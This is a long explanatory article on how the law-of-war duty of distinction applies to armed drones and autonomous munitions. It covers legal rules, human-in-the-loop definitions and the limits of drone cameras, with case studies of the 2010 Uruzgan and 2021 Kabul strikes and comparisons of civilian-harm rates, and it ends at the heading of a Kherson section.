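# Remotely piloted and autonomous weapons: how the operator's position affects the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets

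## What does the law require, and which weapons are being compared?

Remotely piloted weapons, such as armed drones, and autonomous weapons are all unmanned, but they differ in how much of an attack a person carries out. The operator of a remotely piloted weapon watches its video and chooses the target and the moment of attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some autonomous weapons are supervised, meaning that a person watches the weapon and can stop it. The law of war (also called international humanitarian law) applies to all of these weapons, as it does to rifles and artillery. Its basic rule for attackers is distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives and fighters, never at civilians or civilian objects.

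### One truck, three attacks

A white pickup truck on a dirt road in a country at war might be carrying mortars for a local armed group or irrigation pipe for a farmer, since both use the same model.

Suppose first that a remotely piloted drone carries out the attack. Its operator, at an air base 10,000 km away, has watched the truck through the drone's camera for twenty minutes. She has seen two men carry a tube and a heavy plate out of a shed and load them into the back. She judges that the load is a mortar, waits until the road around the truck is empty, and fires. The machine keeps the aircraft in the air and steers the missile to the spot she has marked. In practice a crew shares her work, and Weizmann, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft and International Law*, describes a pilot, a second operator for the payload, and analysts who add intelligence from other sources.

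A supervised weapon could also do this job. A soldier 5 km from the road has launched a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. Its software compares the camera image with a target profile, the set of sensor signs that triggers an attack. Here the profile is the shape of a pickup with a long object in the back. The software finds a match and begins the attack. A still picture and a warning appear on the soldier's tablet, and he has ten seconds to press "stop". If he does nothing, the munition hits the truck.

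In the unsupervised version, the same soldier launches the same munition with no radio link, because the enemy is jamming the area. He has a report that mortar teams will use the road that afternoon. He sets the search area, the profile and a time limit. Forty minutes later the munition finds a match and dives, and he may never learn which truck it hit.

The operator of the piloted drone made a decision about this particular truck. The soldier who launched without a link decided about a type of truck, within a given area and period. The supervising soldier made the same general decision, but then had a short time to veto the result.

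### The rules for the attacker

The main written rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), which states adopted in 1977 for international armed conflicts. Under the general duty in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits making civilians the object of attack and prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

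These rules mostly govern how a weapon is used and only rarely the weapon itself. The article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* relies heavily on this point to argue that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. It gives the example of an anti-tank munition that sometimes mistakes heavy construction vehicles for tanks. That munition may be the most discriminating weapon available against an enemy armoured column in open country, but launching it near a busy quarry could break the law.

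Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian. A tank is military by nature, so recognising it as a tank is almost enough to establish that it is a military objective. A pickup becomes a military objective through its use, so its outline, which a camera and software pick up most easily, does little to establish its status. The attacker needs to know what is in the back and what the people in the truck intend to do with it.

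An attacker must assess those people separately. Members of a state's armed forces are lawful targets. As Weizmann sets out the law, members of an organised armed group are also lawful targets if their continuous function is to take a direct part in the fighting. Everyone else is a civilian and loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities. According to Weizmann, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm one side's military operations or to cause death, injury or destruction, it causes that harm directly, and the person means it to help one side at the expense of the other. Preparing the act, travelling to it and returning all count as part of it. A villager who joins a mortar attack for one night is therefore a target on the way there and back, but he is protected again when he drives the same truck to market the next morning.

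Attackers often cannot be sure whether a target is civilian. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article gives a figure for how much doubt is enough. A human operator can leave the threshold vague, but when software scores how well an image matches a target profile, somebody has to choose the score at which it attacks.

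Fighters can regain protection too. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, so long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The protection covers anyone an attacker should recognise as out of the fight, whatever the attacker believed. Surrender has to be clear, for example through raised hands, a white flag or weapons laid on the ground. Being wounded is not enough by itself, because a wounded fighter who keeps shooting remains a target.

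Article 57 tells attackers what to do about all this in practice. They must take constant care to spare civilians, and they owe feasible precautions, the practical steps needed to verify targets and limit harm. These come down to a few duties:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the law does not protect it;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid harm to civilians, or at least keep it as small as possible;
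- refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive;
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive.

Which precautions are feasible depends on equipment and time. On Weizmann's reading, a party must use the most effective means reasonably available to get reliable information, and must seek more if doubt remains. The law allows for the shorter time to check a target that appears suddenly. Weizmann adds that long surveillance by drone can make more precautions possible, which is an argument for using drones but also means the law can require more of those who have them.

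### Distinction is not proportionality

The word "excessive" in Article 57 belongs to proportionality, which is often confused with distinction in discussions of drone strikes. Proportionality applies to harm that an attacker expects to cause *incidentally* while attacking a military objective. The attacker weighs that harm against the attack's concrete and direct military advantage, and Article 51 classes the attack as indiscriminate if the harm would be excessive. The law therefore permits some attacks that the attacker knows will kill civilians.

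Distinction, unlike proportionality, doesn't involve weighing civilian harm against military advantage. A pickup carrying a mortar is still a military objective when it stops outside a bakery, though the people queuing for bread then matter to the proportionality assessment. If the pickup is carrying pipe, the farmer driving it isn't a lawful target, however great the military advantage. An operator or software that mistakes the farmer's truck for a mortar carrier has produced a false positive, a civilian person or object wrongly classified as a target. A strike on that truck may kill only the farmer, and the proportionality assessment beforehand may have seemed sound because he had been counted as an enemy.

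### Who is bound, and what they must know

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not joined it either. These six states include several of the leading makers and users of armed drones.

States outside the treaty are still bound by most of these duties through customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Custom obliges them to respect distinction, to refrain from indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and to spare those who are hors de combat. According to *Bombs, Bots*, nearly a third of the rules in the Red Cross study of customary law involve distinction. Weizmann treats the duties of constant care and feasible precautions as custom in every type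 of armed conflict. That matters for the pickup because a state fighting an armed group is usually in a non-international conflict, to which Additional Protocol I does not apply as a treaty. The doubt rule is less firmly established in custom. The United States long denied that custom contained one, but in July 2023 it revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective.

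Courts and investigators use the Rendulic rule to judge the person who ordered an attack. It is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. In hindsight the destruction was not militarily necessary, but a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over it in the Hostages Case, because it judged his decision on the situation as it had appeared to him. Under the rule today, people who plan, authorise or carry out an attack are judged on how they assessed the information reasonably available to them at the time.

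The rule places different burdens on different attackers. *Bombs, Bots* compares infantry clearing a trench with a helicopter crew supporting them. The infantry can see a wounded man and hear him scream, so under the law they should recognise that he is out of the fight. The crew may have no way of knowing this, and the law does not require them to.

Taken alone, this rule would reward attackers for not looking. The duty to verify counters that incentive, because information counts as available if the attacker could reasonably have obtained it. An army with a camera drone over the road cannot excuse a strike on the farmer by showing that the soldier who ordered it never asked for the picture. But the rule covers only what was available at the time of the decision, and for an unsupervised weapon the last human decision is the launch. The soldier's information about the road was forty minutes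 old when the munition dived. Lawyers dispute whether a person must identify each target, and an honest mistake does not by itself make a strike a war crime, but the soldier must still take precautions before the launch.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials often describe human control by a person's place in a loop of decisions. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until that person has chosen the target, "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself unless that person stops it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene after activation. The pickup's three attackers fall into these classes in the order they appeared.

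The most cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This expressly includes "operator-supervised" systems, which let a person end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

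Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous under the directive depends largely on the word "specific". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is only a class. "Pickups with a long object in the back" is also a class, so a munition that searches for them is autonomous even if a soldier typed in the description. A weapon can automate a great deal and remain semi-autonomous as long as the operator chooses the target. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, prioritize them, time the shot and provide terminal guidance, which steers the weapon over the last stretch to a target that a person has usually already marked.

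Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as an example of semi-autonomous weapons.

In US policy, a supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that attacks unless a person overrides it. Journalists and officials sometimes also call a piloted drone "human-supervised", meaning that a person is in charge of it, but a piloted drone attacks only if that person acts. People use the phrase "in the loop" just as loosely. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under Directive 3000.09 a human has always been "in the loop" with autonomous capabilities. The text of the directive doesn't guarantee this. It requires designs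 that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets out how weapons that select their own targets can be approved.

For most of those weapons, senior officials must approve the project before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the requirement in an urgent case. Supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming materiel are exempt. An autonomous munition that targets occupied pickup trucks would not fit that exemption.

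A setting or an order can also move the same machine from one class to another. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. A product name or brochure is therefore poor evidence of who chose the target in a given strike.

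The US wording may be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), a draft dated 3 November, still quotes the 2023 text as the standard definition. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Under the bill, the phrase would require that operators have a way to supervise and intervene, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets.

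International talks have moved slowly. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, found no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood report that the government experts who meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have since settled on one. It largely follows the American definition but adds that the weapon can engage a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood consider this still too broad, because debris from a missile shot down by a purely defensive system can also kill. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that the Geneva group has also replaced the older slogan "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to describe the human role.

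The choice of definition affects which weapons count as autonomous. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", then declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry shaped the definition to permit the declaration. The ministry has since softened the wording. The broad American definition includes ship-defence guns and radar-seeking missiles that navies and air forces have used for decades.

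### Four parts of the operator's position

Autonomy is a matter of degree, as Hepworth and colleagues point out, and the three classes leave out much that matters for distinction. Writers on drones often call the operator "remote" or "removed", which can mean several things at once. The operator's position is clearer when split into four parts that an investigator could measure after a strike. For the imagined attacks on the pickup, the four parts are as follows.

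| | Piloted drone | Supervised munition | Unsupervised munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical distance from operator to truck | 10,000 km | 5 km | 5 km |
| What the sensors show the operator | Live video of the truck, the men and the road | One still picture and a warning | Nothing |
| Time from a person's last look to impact | The missile's flight time plus the delay on the video link | Up to ten seconds, if the soldier looks at all | Nobody has looked at this truck |
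| Choices the machine makes | How to steer the missile | Which truck, when to attack, how to steer | The same, with no possible veto |

Physical distance is the easiest to measure but often the least informative. It affects the operator's safety and delays the signal, but what the operator sees depends on the camera's distance from the truck, its resolution and angle, and the weather. A pilot on another continent sees the same thing as one in the next valley if both receive the same video.

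"What the sensors show" has to mean what they show to a human, because the unsupervised munition may carry an excellent camera, but no one sees its image before the explosion. An investigator would ask how large a person appeared on the screen, whether the image showed colour or only heat, and how much of the surroundings fitted into the frame.

The time since a person last looked at the target matters because the facts on which the law depends can change. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the single tanks that the swarm finds are still the group that the commander selected. The problem is worse with pickups, which, unlike tanks, may be civilian vehicles.

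The loop phrases describe only the last part, the choices that the machine makes, and they describe it roughly. If a piloted drone's software draws a box around the truck and labels it "hostile", the operator still makes the choice, but she starts with the software's assessment in front of her. She may rely on the label even when the video gives her reason to doubt it, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.

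Together, the four parts explain how a pilot 10,000 km away can be closer to the decision to attack than a soldier 5 km away. The soldier may know the valley far better, and may have driven that road and met the farmers. But with an unsupervised weapon he can use that knowledge only before the launch, when he draws the search area and sets the profile. The pilot can apply what she knows to this particular truck until she fires. If a child climbs into the back while she is watching, she can hold her fire. If the tube turns out to be a pipe, she can call off the attack, as Article 57 requires once it becomes apparent that a target is not military. Nobody is watching during the unsupervised munition's final dive, so nobody could see then that the target was not military.

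## What can a remote pilot see, and why do mistakes still happen?

The imagined pilot could call off her attack on the pickup because she saw that the tube was a pipe. A real crew may not see as clearly. A man on a drone's screen can be as little as a dozen pixels wide, and the officer who orders the attack may have only heard the video described over the radio.

### From the camera to the commander

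The best-documented example is the flight of a US Air Force MQ-1 Predator drone over southern Afghanistan on 21 February 2010, which the US Army later investigated almost minute by minute. *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, uses the army's files to trace the signal. A crew at Kandahar launched the aircraft over a direct radio link, then handed it to a second crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, about 11,000 km away. From then on, the video travelled to a satellite, then to a ground station at Ramstein in Germany, and then through fibre-optic cable under the Atlantic and across the United States.

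The pilot, in Nevada, flew the aircraft and spoke on the radio. A sensor operator beside him aimed and focused the camera, which could switch between colour and infrared. A third crew member, the mission coordinator, exchanged text messages with video analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida, whom the air force calls screeners. The screeners and command posts in Afghanistan received the same video as the crew. Lewis and Vavrichek point out in *Rethinking the Drone War* (2016) that the screeners were trained to interpret such images, unlike the crew, but could not speak to the troops on the ground. A screener who noticed a child had to type a message. The coordinator read it out, the pilot decided how to phrase it over the radio, and a controller on the ground (the soldier who directs aircraft for a unit) told the unit's commander. The commander, an army captain, decided whether to attack.

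The satellite link usually adds a delay of a second or two, in which time a walking man moves two or three metres. The satellite sits about 36,000 km above the equator, so the video signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and down, and a command to the camera takes as long to go back. Encoding, relaying and decoding account for the rest. The delay makes it harder to steer onto a moving target, but it does little to explain mistaken identity, since the Predator crew in 2010 watched the same vehicles for hours and still misidentified the people in them.

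Compression does more damage to the picture. Uncompressed colour video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at 30 frames a second, needs about 1.5 billion bits a second. If the link carries 5 million bits a second, the software has to shrink the video about 300-fold. It does this mostly by sending only what changes between frames and by smoothing out fine, low-contrast detail. A truck on a pale road stays clear, but a dark stick held against dark clothing may blur or disappear.

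### What 13 pixels can identify

A rough rule for what people can make out in an image dates from 1958, when John Johnson, a scientist at a US Army night-vision laboratory, presented his experiments with volunteers. He showed them scale models of targets through image intensifiers and recorded how fine the image had to be for each task, measured in line pairs across the object. One line pair equals two pixels on a modern screen. For an even chance of success, an observer needed about one line pair to detect an object, four to recognise it as a person rather than a car, and 6.4 (about 13 pixels) to identify it more closely, for example as a man or a woman.

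A person is about 0.5 m wide, so an image that shows one 13 pixels wide has a scale of roughly 4 cm per pixel. At that scale, an image 1,920 pixels wide covers only about 75 m of ground.

| Task (50% chance of success) | Pixels across a person 0.5 m wide | Ground per pixel | Width of ground in a 1,920-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is there | 2 | 25 cm | 480 m |
| Recognise a person, not a car | 8 | 6 cm | 120 m |
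| Tell a man from a woman | 13 | 4 cm | 75 m |

Three vehicles spread out along a road may not fit into a view 75 m wide. The crew then has to choose between watching the whole group and looking closely at one truck. Children are harder to identify than adults because a child 0.3 m wide reaches 13 pixels only when the crew narrows the view to about 45 m. On an older screen 640 pixels wide, the view that identifies an adult covers only 25 m.

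These numbers are optimistic, because an even chance is a poor standard for a decision to kill. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, by Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, adds that later models account for weather, the rest of the scene and the object's position, and that researchers have done little to test how much observers differ. "Identify" can also mean something far stricter. *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2014* (2026), a guide from the surveillance camera maker Axis Communications, gives 250 pixels per metre as the density needed to identify an individual. At that density, an image 1,920 pixels wide would cover less than 8 m. The guide rates 25 pixels per metre, about the density in the 75 m example, as good enough only for detection.

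An observer with a clear image can correctly identify a man holding something long and still not know whether he belongs to an armed group or is taking a direct part in the fighting. Whether the man is a lawful target depends on those facts. Lewis and Vavrichek describe Afghans who died because they seemed to be planting roadside bombs when they were digging drainage ditches, and others whose farm tools looked like weapons. A sharper camera might have saved some of the people with tools, but it would have helped the men at the ditch less, because their digging may already have been clearly visible.

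Even a correctly identified rifle may be weak evidence that the person carrying it is hostile. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer who watched the Predator's video at Kandahar in 2010, told the army's investigators that everybody in Afghanistan had a weapon. He wanted to see something heavier, such as a mortar, or a larger number of weapons before he would infer hostile intent.

### The case for piloted drones

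Drones give their crews more chances to identify a target correctly than many other aircraft. Two F-15E jets that arrived over Uruzgan during the Predator's watch were built to fly at more than twice the speed of sound, and their pilots depended on sensors to find a target at all. A drone can circle over one house or car for hours, so its crew can learn who comes and goes, wait until bystanders leave, and then use a guided missile small enough to hit a single car. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes the commander of a US drone wing boasting that "we own time". Senior officers told the Los Angeles Times that drones had vastly improved their ability to tell friend from foe, but the newspaper's article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* warns that commanders watching video can be tempted to decide before they understand what they are seeing.

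Strikes by crewed aircraft have also gone terribly wrong. In September 2009, two F-15 pilots near Kunduz saw crowds around two hijacked fuel tankers and proposed a low pass to scatter them. A German commander overruled the pilots and ordered the attack, although his garrison was 10 km away. Geographical Imaginations collects estimates of the civilian dead that range from 60 to more than 140.

Drone crews can still fear for troops on the ground, even though, as advocates also point out, they are in no danger themselves and never need to fire in self-defence. In both cases below, the people behind the drone believed that they were protecting American troops from an imminent attack. The Predator pilot in the Uruzgan case told investigators that he had made the most "conservative" call, meaning the one that kept the soldiers on the ground safe. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander,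 had always taken a conservative call to mean not firing.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Before dawn, a US Special Forces team and Afghan troops flew in to search the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, at first light. They were listening to Taliban radio traffic that suggested fighters were gathering to attack them. About 5.5 km to the north, the Predator crew was following two vehicles, and later three, on a mountain road.

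The vehicles carried more than thirty civilians, including students, shopkeepers, men hoping for work in Iran, and families on their way to doctors or relatives. Most were Hazaras, a people the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety.

Geographical Imaginations reconstructs the sequence from the army's interviews and transcripts. At 5.34 a.m. the pilot and sensor operator thought they saw a rifle. The screeners called a "possible weapon", and the pilot told the controller at Khod straight away. Two minutes later the screeners reported a child near one of the vehicles, and soon afterwards two children. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to call children than rifles. The pilot passed the report on as two "possible children". He later said he used that wording for any call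 the crew was unsure of. At 5.41 he saw what looked like a scuffle in the back of a truck and, without consulting the screeners, told the controller that the men might be using human shields.

At 6.17 the travellers stopped for the dawn prayer, and the sensor operator took the praying as a sign that they were Taliban. Shortly before 7.00 the two F-15s flew over. The vehicles turned west, away from the direct route to Khod, and the controller and the crew began to discuss whether the vehicles were circling round to attack from the flank. At 7.10 the lead screener in Florida wrote that they appeared to be leaving the area. The coordinator answered that they might be flanking. She replied that they were too far from the troops for that, but the crew never passed her assessment to the controller.

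After 7.30 the pilot relayed the screeners' new count of 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. When asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers, the crew said early teens before checking with the screeners in Florida, who then agreed and later cut the number to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

Cowan reached the command post in Kandahar shortly after 8.00 and advised that the video showed no hostile act or intent. His commander agreed to have helicopters force the vehicles to stop so soldiers could search them and question the passengers. The captain at Khod did not know about this plan. He had heard more Taliban radio traffic and reports of women and children leaving nearby villages, and he believed the enemy was surrounding him. He cleared two Kiowa helicopters to attack the vehicles, which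 were by then about 15 km from Khod.

The helicopter crews could not see the drone's video. According to Lewis and Vavrichek, the crews were told about weapons and men of military age but not about children. They hit the vehicles with Hellfire missiles and fired rockets at individuals, then stopped when they saw people running in the bright colours that Afghan women wear. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

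Part of the problem was the camera, whose resolution Cowan called fairly poor. Nobody could tell from 14,000 feet whether the long objects were rifles, and the screeners counted no women in vehicles that were carrying women. The view was too narrow to show the whole landscape, and the pilot repeatedly could not tell which way the road would bend. No image could show who was talking on the Taliban's radios. The captain and his controller suspected that one of the voices came from the convoy but had no way to check.

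People had the rest of the information and did not use it or pass it on. The screeners had seen children, but the captain heard only a weakened version of this. Anyone with a map could have worked out that the convoy had almost tripled its distance from his troops. A colonel at Bagram who pressed for a strike admitted that he had never consulted a map and had missed the symbol on the video that gave the direction of travel. When men got out of the vehicles without rifles, the crew reasoned that the men must have left their rifles inside. Lewis and Vavrichek add that the crew once told the ground team that the screeners had reported two weapons in a particular vehicle, when the screeners had not.

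The command post in Kandahar might have caught these errors earlier, but the officer running it that night had been in the job for three weeks. His superiors were asleep and he didn't wake any of them. The log has no entries for two hours after 5.36.

Working from the same poor video as the pilot, Cowan saw no sign of hostility and the lead screener saw a convoy leaving the area. Their readings are the best evidence that a better camera would not have been enough, though a sharp picture of a woman or a small child might have ended the argument at once.

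It is less clear which of the people involved were most at fault. The army's investigators heavily blamed the crew, whose reporting they called "inaccurate and unprofessional" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010). One investigator counted 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed determined to confirm a good target, and 13 where it altered the screeners' assessments to match. The squadron's commander objected that the crew's talk had not been heard outside the cockpit, and that the controller on the ground had been leaning towards an attack before the crew was. Gregory thinks both sides are partly right, because soldiers at Khod had already portrayed the convoy as a threat and the crew adopted and strengthened that account. The transcript alone would give a lopsided picture, because it records the crew in Nevada at length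 but not the discussions at Kandahar or Bagram.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Eleven years later, the US military had better drones and many lessons to draw on. During the evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport. Three days later, intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

A team in Qatar, about 2,000 km from the city, directed the surveillance, and the ground commander at the airport approved the attack, as Janes reported. Early in the day the team focused on a Corolla at a place it wrongly linked to Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The team followed him for eight hours.

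Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes how the team interpreted Ahmadi's actions that day. His boss handed him a laptop bag, and earlier intelligence indicated that the airport bomber's group had used one. He filled large containers with water because the supply at his home was unreliable, and the team mistook the containers for explosives. He stopped at his employer's office, which the team did not know belonged to an aid organisation. In the late afternoon he drove into the courtyard of his home, and a man came out to meet the car. The team judged the man to be a combatant because he was with Ahmadi. The man was Ahmadi's cousin and had once worked as a contractor for the US military.

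A Reaper drone fired a single Hellfire missile at the car. The U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, which Lieutenant General Sami Said led, confirmed that the strike killed three men and seven children, and that neither the car nor its contents posed any threat.

From above, a container of water looks much like a container of explosive, and eight more hours of video would not have settled which it was. The courtyard's walls also restricted the view. But the footage did show a child in the courtyard two minutes before launch. Said insisted that this was "100 percent not obvious" and that a viewer would have to be looking for it. In a later interview with the *New York Times*, he acknowledged that the footage from nine seconds before launch showed two children and four adults, but again thought the children were easy to miss. Just Security argues that after two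 decades of criticism over dead children, the team should have had a trained person whose job was to look for them.

Two minutes is ample time to cancel an attack, but the warning apparently came too late. According to press reports that Just Security cites, CIA analysts had indications of children at the scene but did not sit with the strike team. Common Dreams relays the *Times*'s account that a CIA drone observed children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. Said was vague about the classified details, but he listed communication breakdowns among the causes and recommended better information sharing.

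He also named confirmation bias, the tendency to read each new fact as support for what one already believes. The white Corolla is the clearest example, because it was the most common car in Afghanistan and so hardly narrowed the search. Yet once the team had settled on Ahmadi, an ordinary bag and water seemed to corroborate that first clue. Each clue was weak evidence, and together they seemed strong only because everyone was interpreting them based on the same initial mistake. Long observation is the drone's great advantage, but here it gave the team eight hours to collect more such clues. Said recommended adding procedures against this bias, including people assigned to argue against the team's assessment.

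Time pressure is the usual defence. Said stressed that the team did not have as much time as his own investigators, while the general in charge of US forces in the region had earlier said that the strike was not rushed. Both could be right, since eight hours is a long time to watch a car but not to investigate its driver. Nobody appears to have used any of that time to find out what the aid organisation's building was.

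### Do drones harm civilians more often than crewed aircraft?

Two investigations cannot show how common such mistakes are. That requires counting attacks and the civilians they harm, and civilian harm is difficult to count when the attacker sees the results only from the air. In July 2008 US aircraft struck a group in the Afghan district of Deh Bala, and a military spokesman said that only extremists had been hit. Local people then found and identified the bodies of a wedding party. Lewis and Vavrichek use the case to show how a misidentification can go unnoticed, because an analyst who mistakes a civilian for a fighter before the strike will count him as a dead fighter afterwards.

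The military knew more about the Kabul strike than it disclosed. Officers learned of possible civilian casualties within 20 minutes. Analysts then went through the video one frame at a time and, within about three hours of the strike, concluded that it had killed three children. Even so, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later called the strike "righteous". Reporters were able to visit the house and establish the full toll, which is seldom possible in remote parts of Yemen or Somalia.

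The most cited comparison comes from Larry Lewis, who co-wrote *Rethinking the Drone War* and studied air attacks in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 for a US military analysis office. He concluded that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to harm civilians as a strike by a crewed aircraft, according to Geographical Imaginations' *drones and civilian casualties in afghanistan* (2013). This is a rate per engagement, meaning per use of force against a target. Some press reports said instead that drones caused ten times as many casualties, which is a different claim. Lewis explained in an exchange in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* that when a strike did harm civilians, the average number harmed was about the same for both kinds of aircraft.

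If crewed aircraft make 1,000 attacks and drones make 100, and ten attacks of each kind harm civilians, the drones' rate is 10 per cent against 1 per cent, but both account for the same number of harmful attacks. In Afghanistan, drones released about 5.4 per cent of the weapons that coalition aircraft used (278 of 5,102 in 2010 and 294 of 5,409 in 2011). If their share of engagements was similar, a tenfold rate would make drones responsible for a little over a third of the attacks that harmed civilians.

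Lewis's data are classified, and Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* notes that only the executive summary is public. Outsiders therefore can't check how many attacks the ratio is based on. Fewer than 300 drone weapons were used a year, so a few bad strikes could change the ratio considerably. Lewis warned against assuming that the same rate would hold elsewhere or at other times.

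He reconstructed the individual strikes that harmed civilians and found three recurring causes. Drone operators and analysts had too little training in telling civilians from fighters and in waiting before firing. Teams in different places failed to share what they knew, and often someone had information that would have stopped the attack. Crews also saw little beyond the immediate target. This problem worsened when they used small weapons to limit the damage, because if the first shot failed, they fired again, sometimes at people who had come to help. All three problems can be reduced without changing the aircraft.

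The public material does not rule out other explanations. Crewed aircraft may more often have supported troops who could see the target from the ground, while drones may have attacked where no such troops were present. Because drones stay and keep filming, the military may also have noticed more of the harm they did. Lewis's reconstructions show what went wrong in the bad drone strikes, but they can't show whether a crewed aircraft, sent against the same target on the same information, would have done better.

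Classifying strikes by which aircraft fired can also hide a drone's role. The Uruzgan strike happened before the period Lewis studied, but such a count would attribute it to crewed helicopters, even though their crews attacked based on a drone's video. For this reason, Gregory argues that drones should not be studied apart from the other aircraft they guide.

Zenko and Wolf's later paper, *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, gives a higher estimate than Lewis's. They calculated that drone strikes were roughly thirty times as likely to result in a civilian death as strikes by crewed aircraft. Their sources were open, an advantage over Lewis's, but they compared different wars. The figures for crewed aircraft came from Afghanistan and the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, while those for drones came from organisations that track individual drone strikes. For Iraq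 and Syria, they averaged estimates from the Pentagon and the monitoring group Airwars, which disagreed about the number of dead. Zenko and Wolf acknowledge that no wholly reliable data exist. Their figure supports Lewis's finding that drone strikes were more likely to harm civilians, but differences between the wars and in how deaths were counted could account for much of the gap.

The difference is smaller when the comparison is limited to one country. Lewis and Vavrichek used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records to compare US operations in Yemen up to August 2014. Civilians died in 19 of 69 confirmed drone strikes (27.5 per cent) and in 8 of 107 other operations (7.5 per cent), so the drone strikes were nearly four times as likely to kill civilians. Lewis and Vavrichek call this result tentative, partly because the "other" group includes operations that the Bureau could not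 classify, some of which may have been drone strikes.

Rates for drones alone have varied just as much. In Pakistan, where Lewis and Vavrichek take all the US strikes to have been by drone, roughly two thirds of strikes before 2008 killed civilians. The share fell to about a third in 2008 and 2009 and to 13 or 14 per cent from 2010. The records list no civilian deaths for the period after President Obama issued stricter rules in 2013. Pilots flew by video link throughout, so the improvement probably came from how the CIA chose and checked its targets, though some of it may reflect how hard it was to count the dead in a region few outsiders could reach.

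## Does a clear view make operators spare civilians?

The crews in Uruzgan and Kabul believed they were watching fighters. Better cameras, training and communication might have corrected this mistake, because the crews were trying to attack fighters. But an operator can recognise a civilian and attack anyway. Distinction requires operators to identify civilians and be willing to spare them, and a camera helps only with identification.

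### The "red zone" in Kherson

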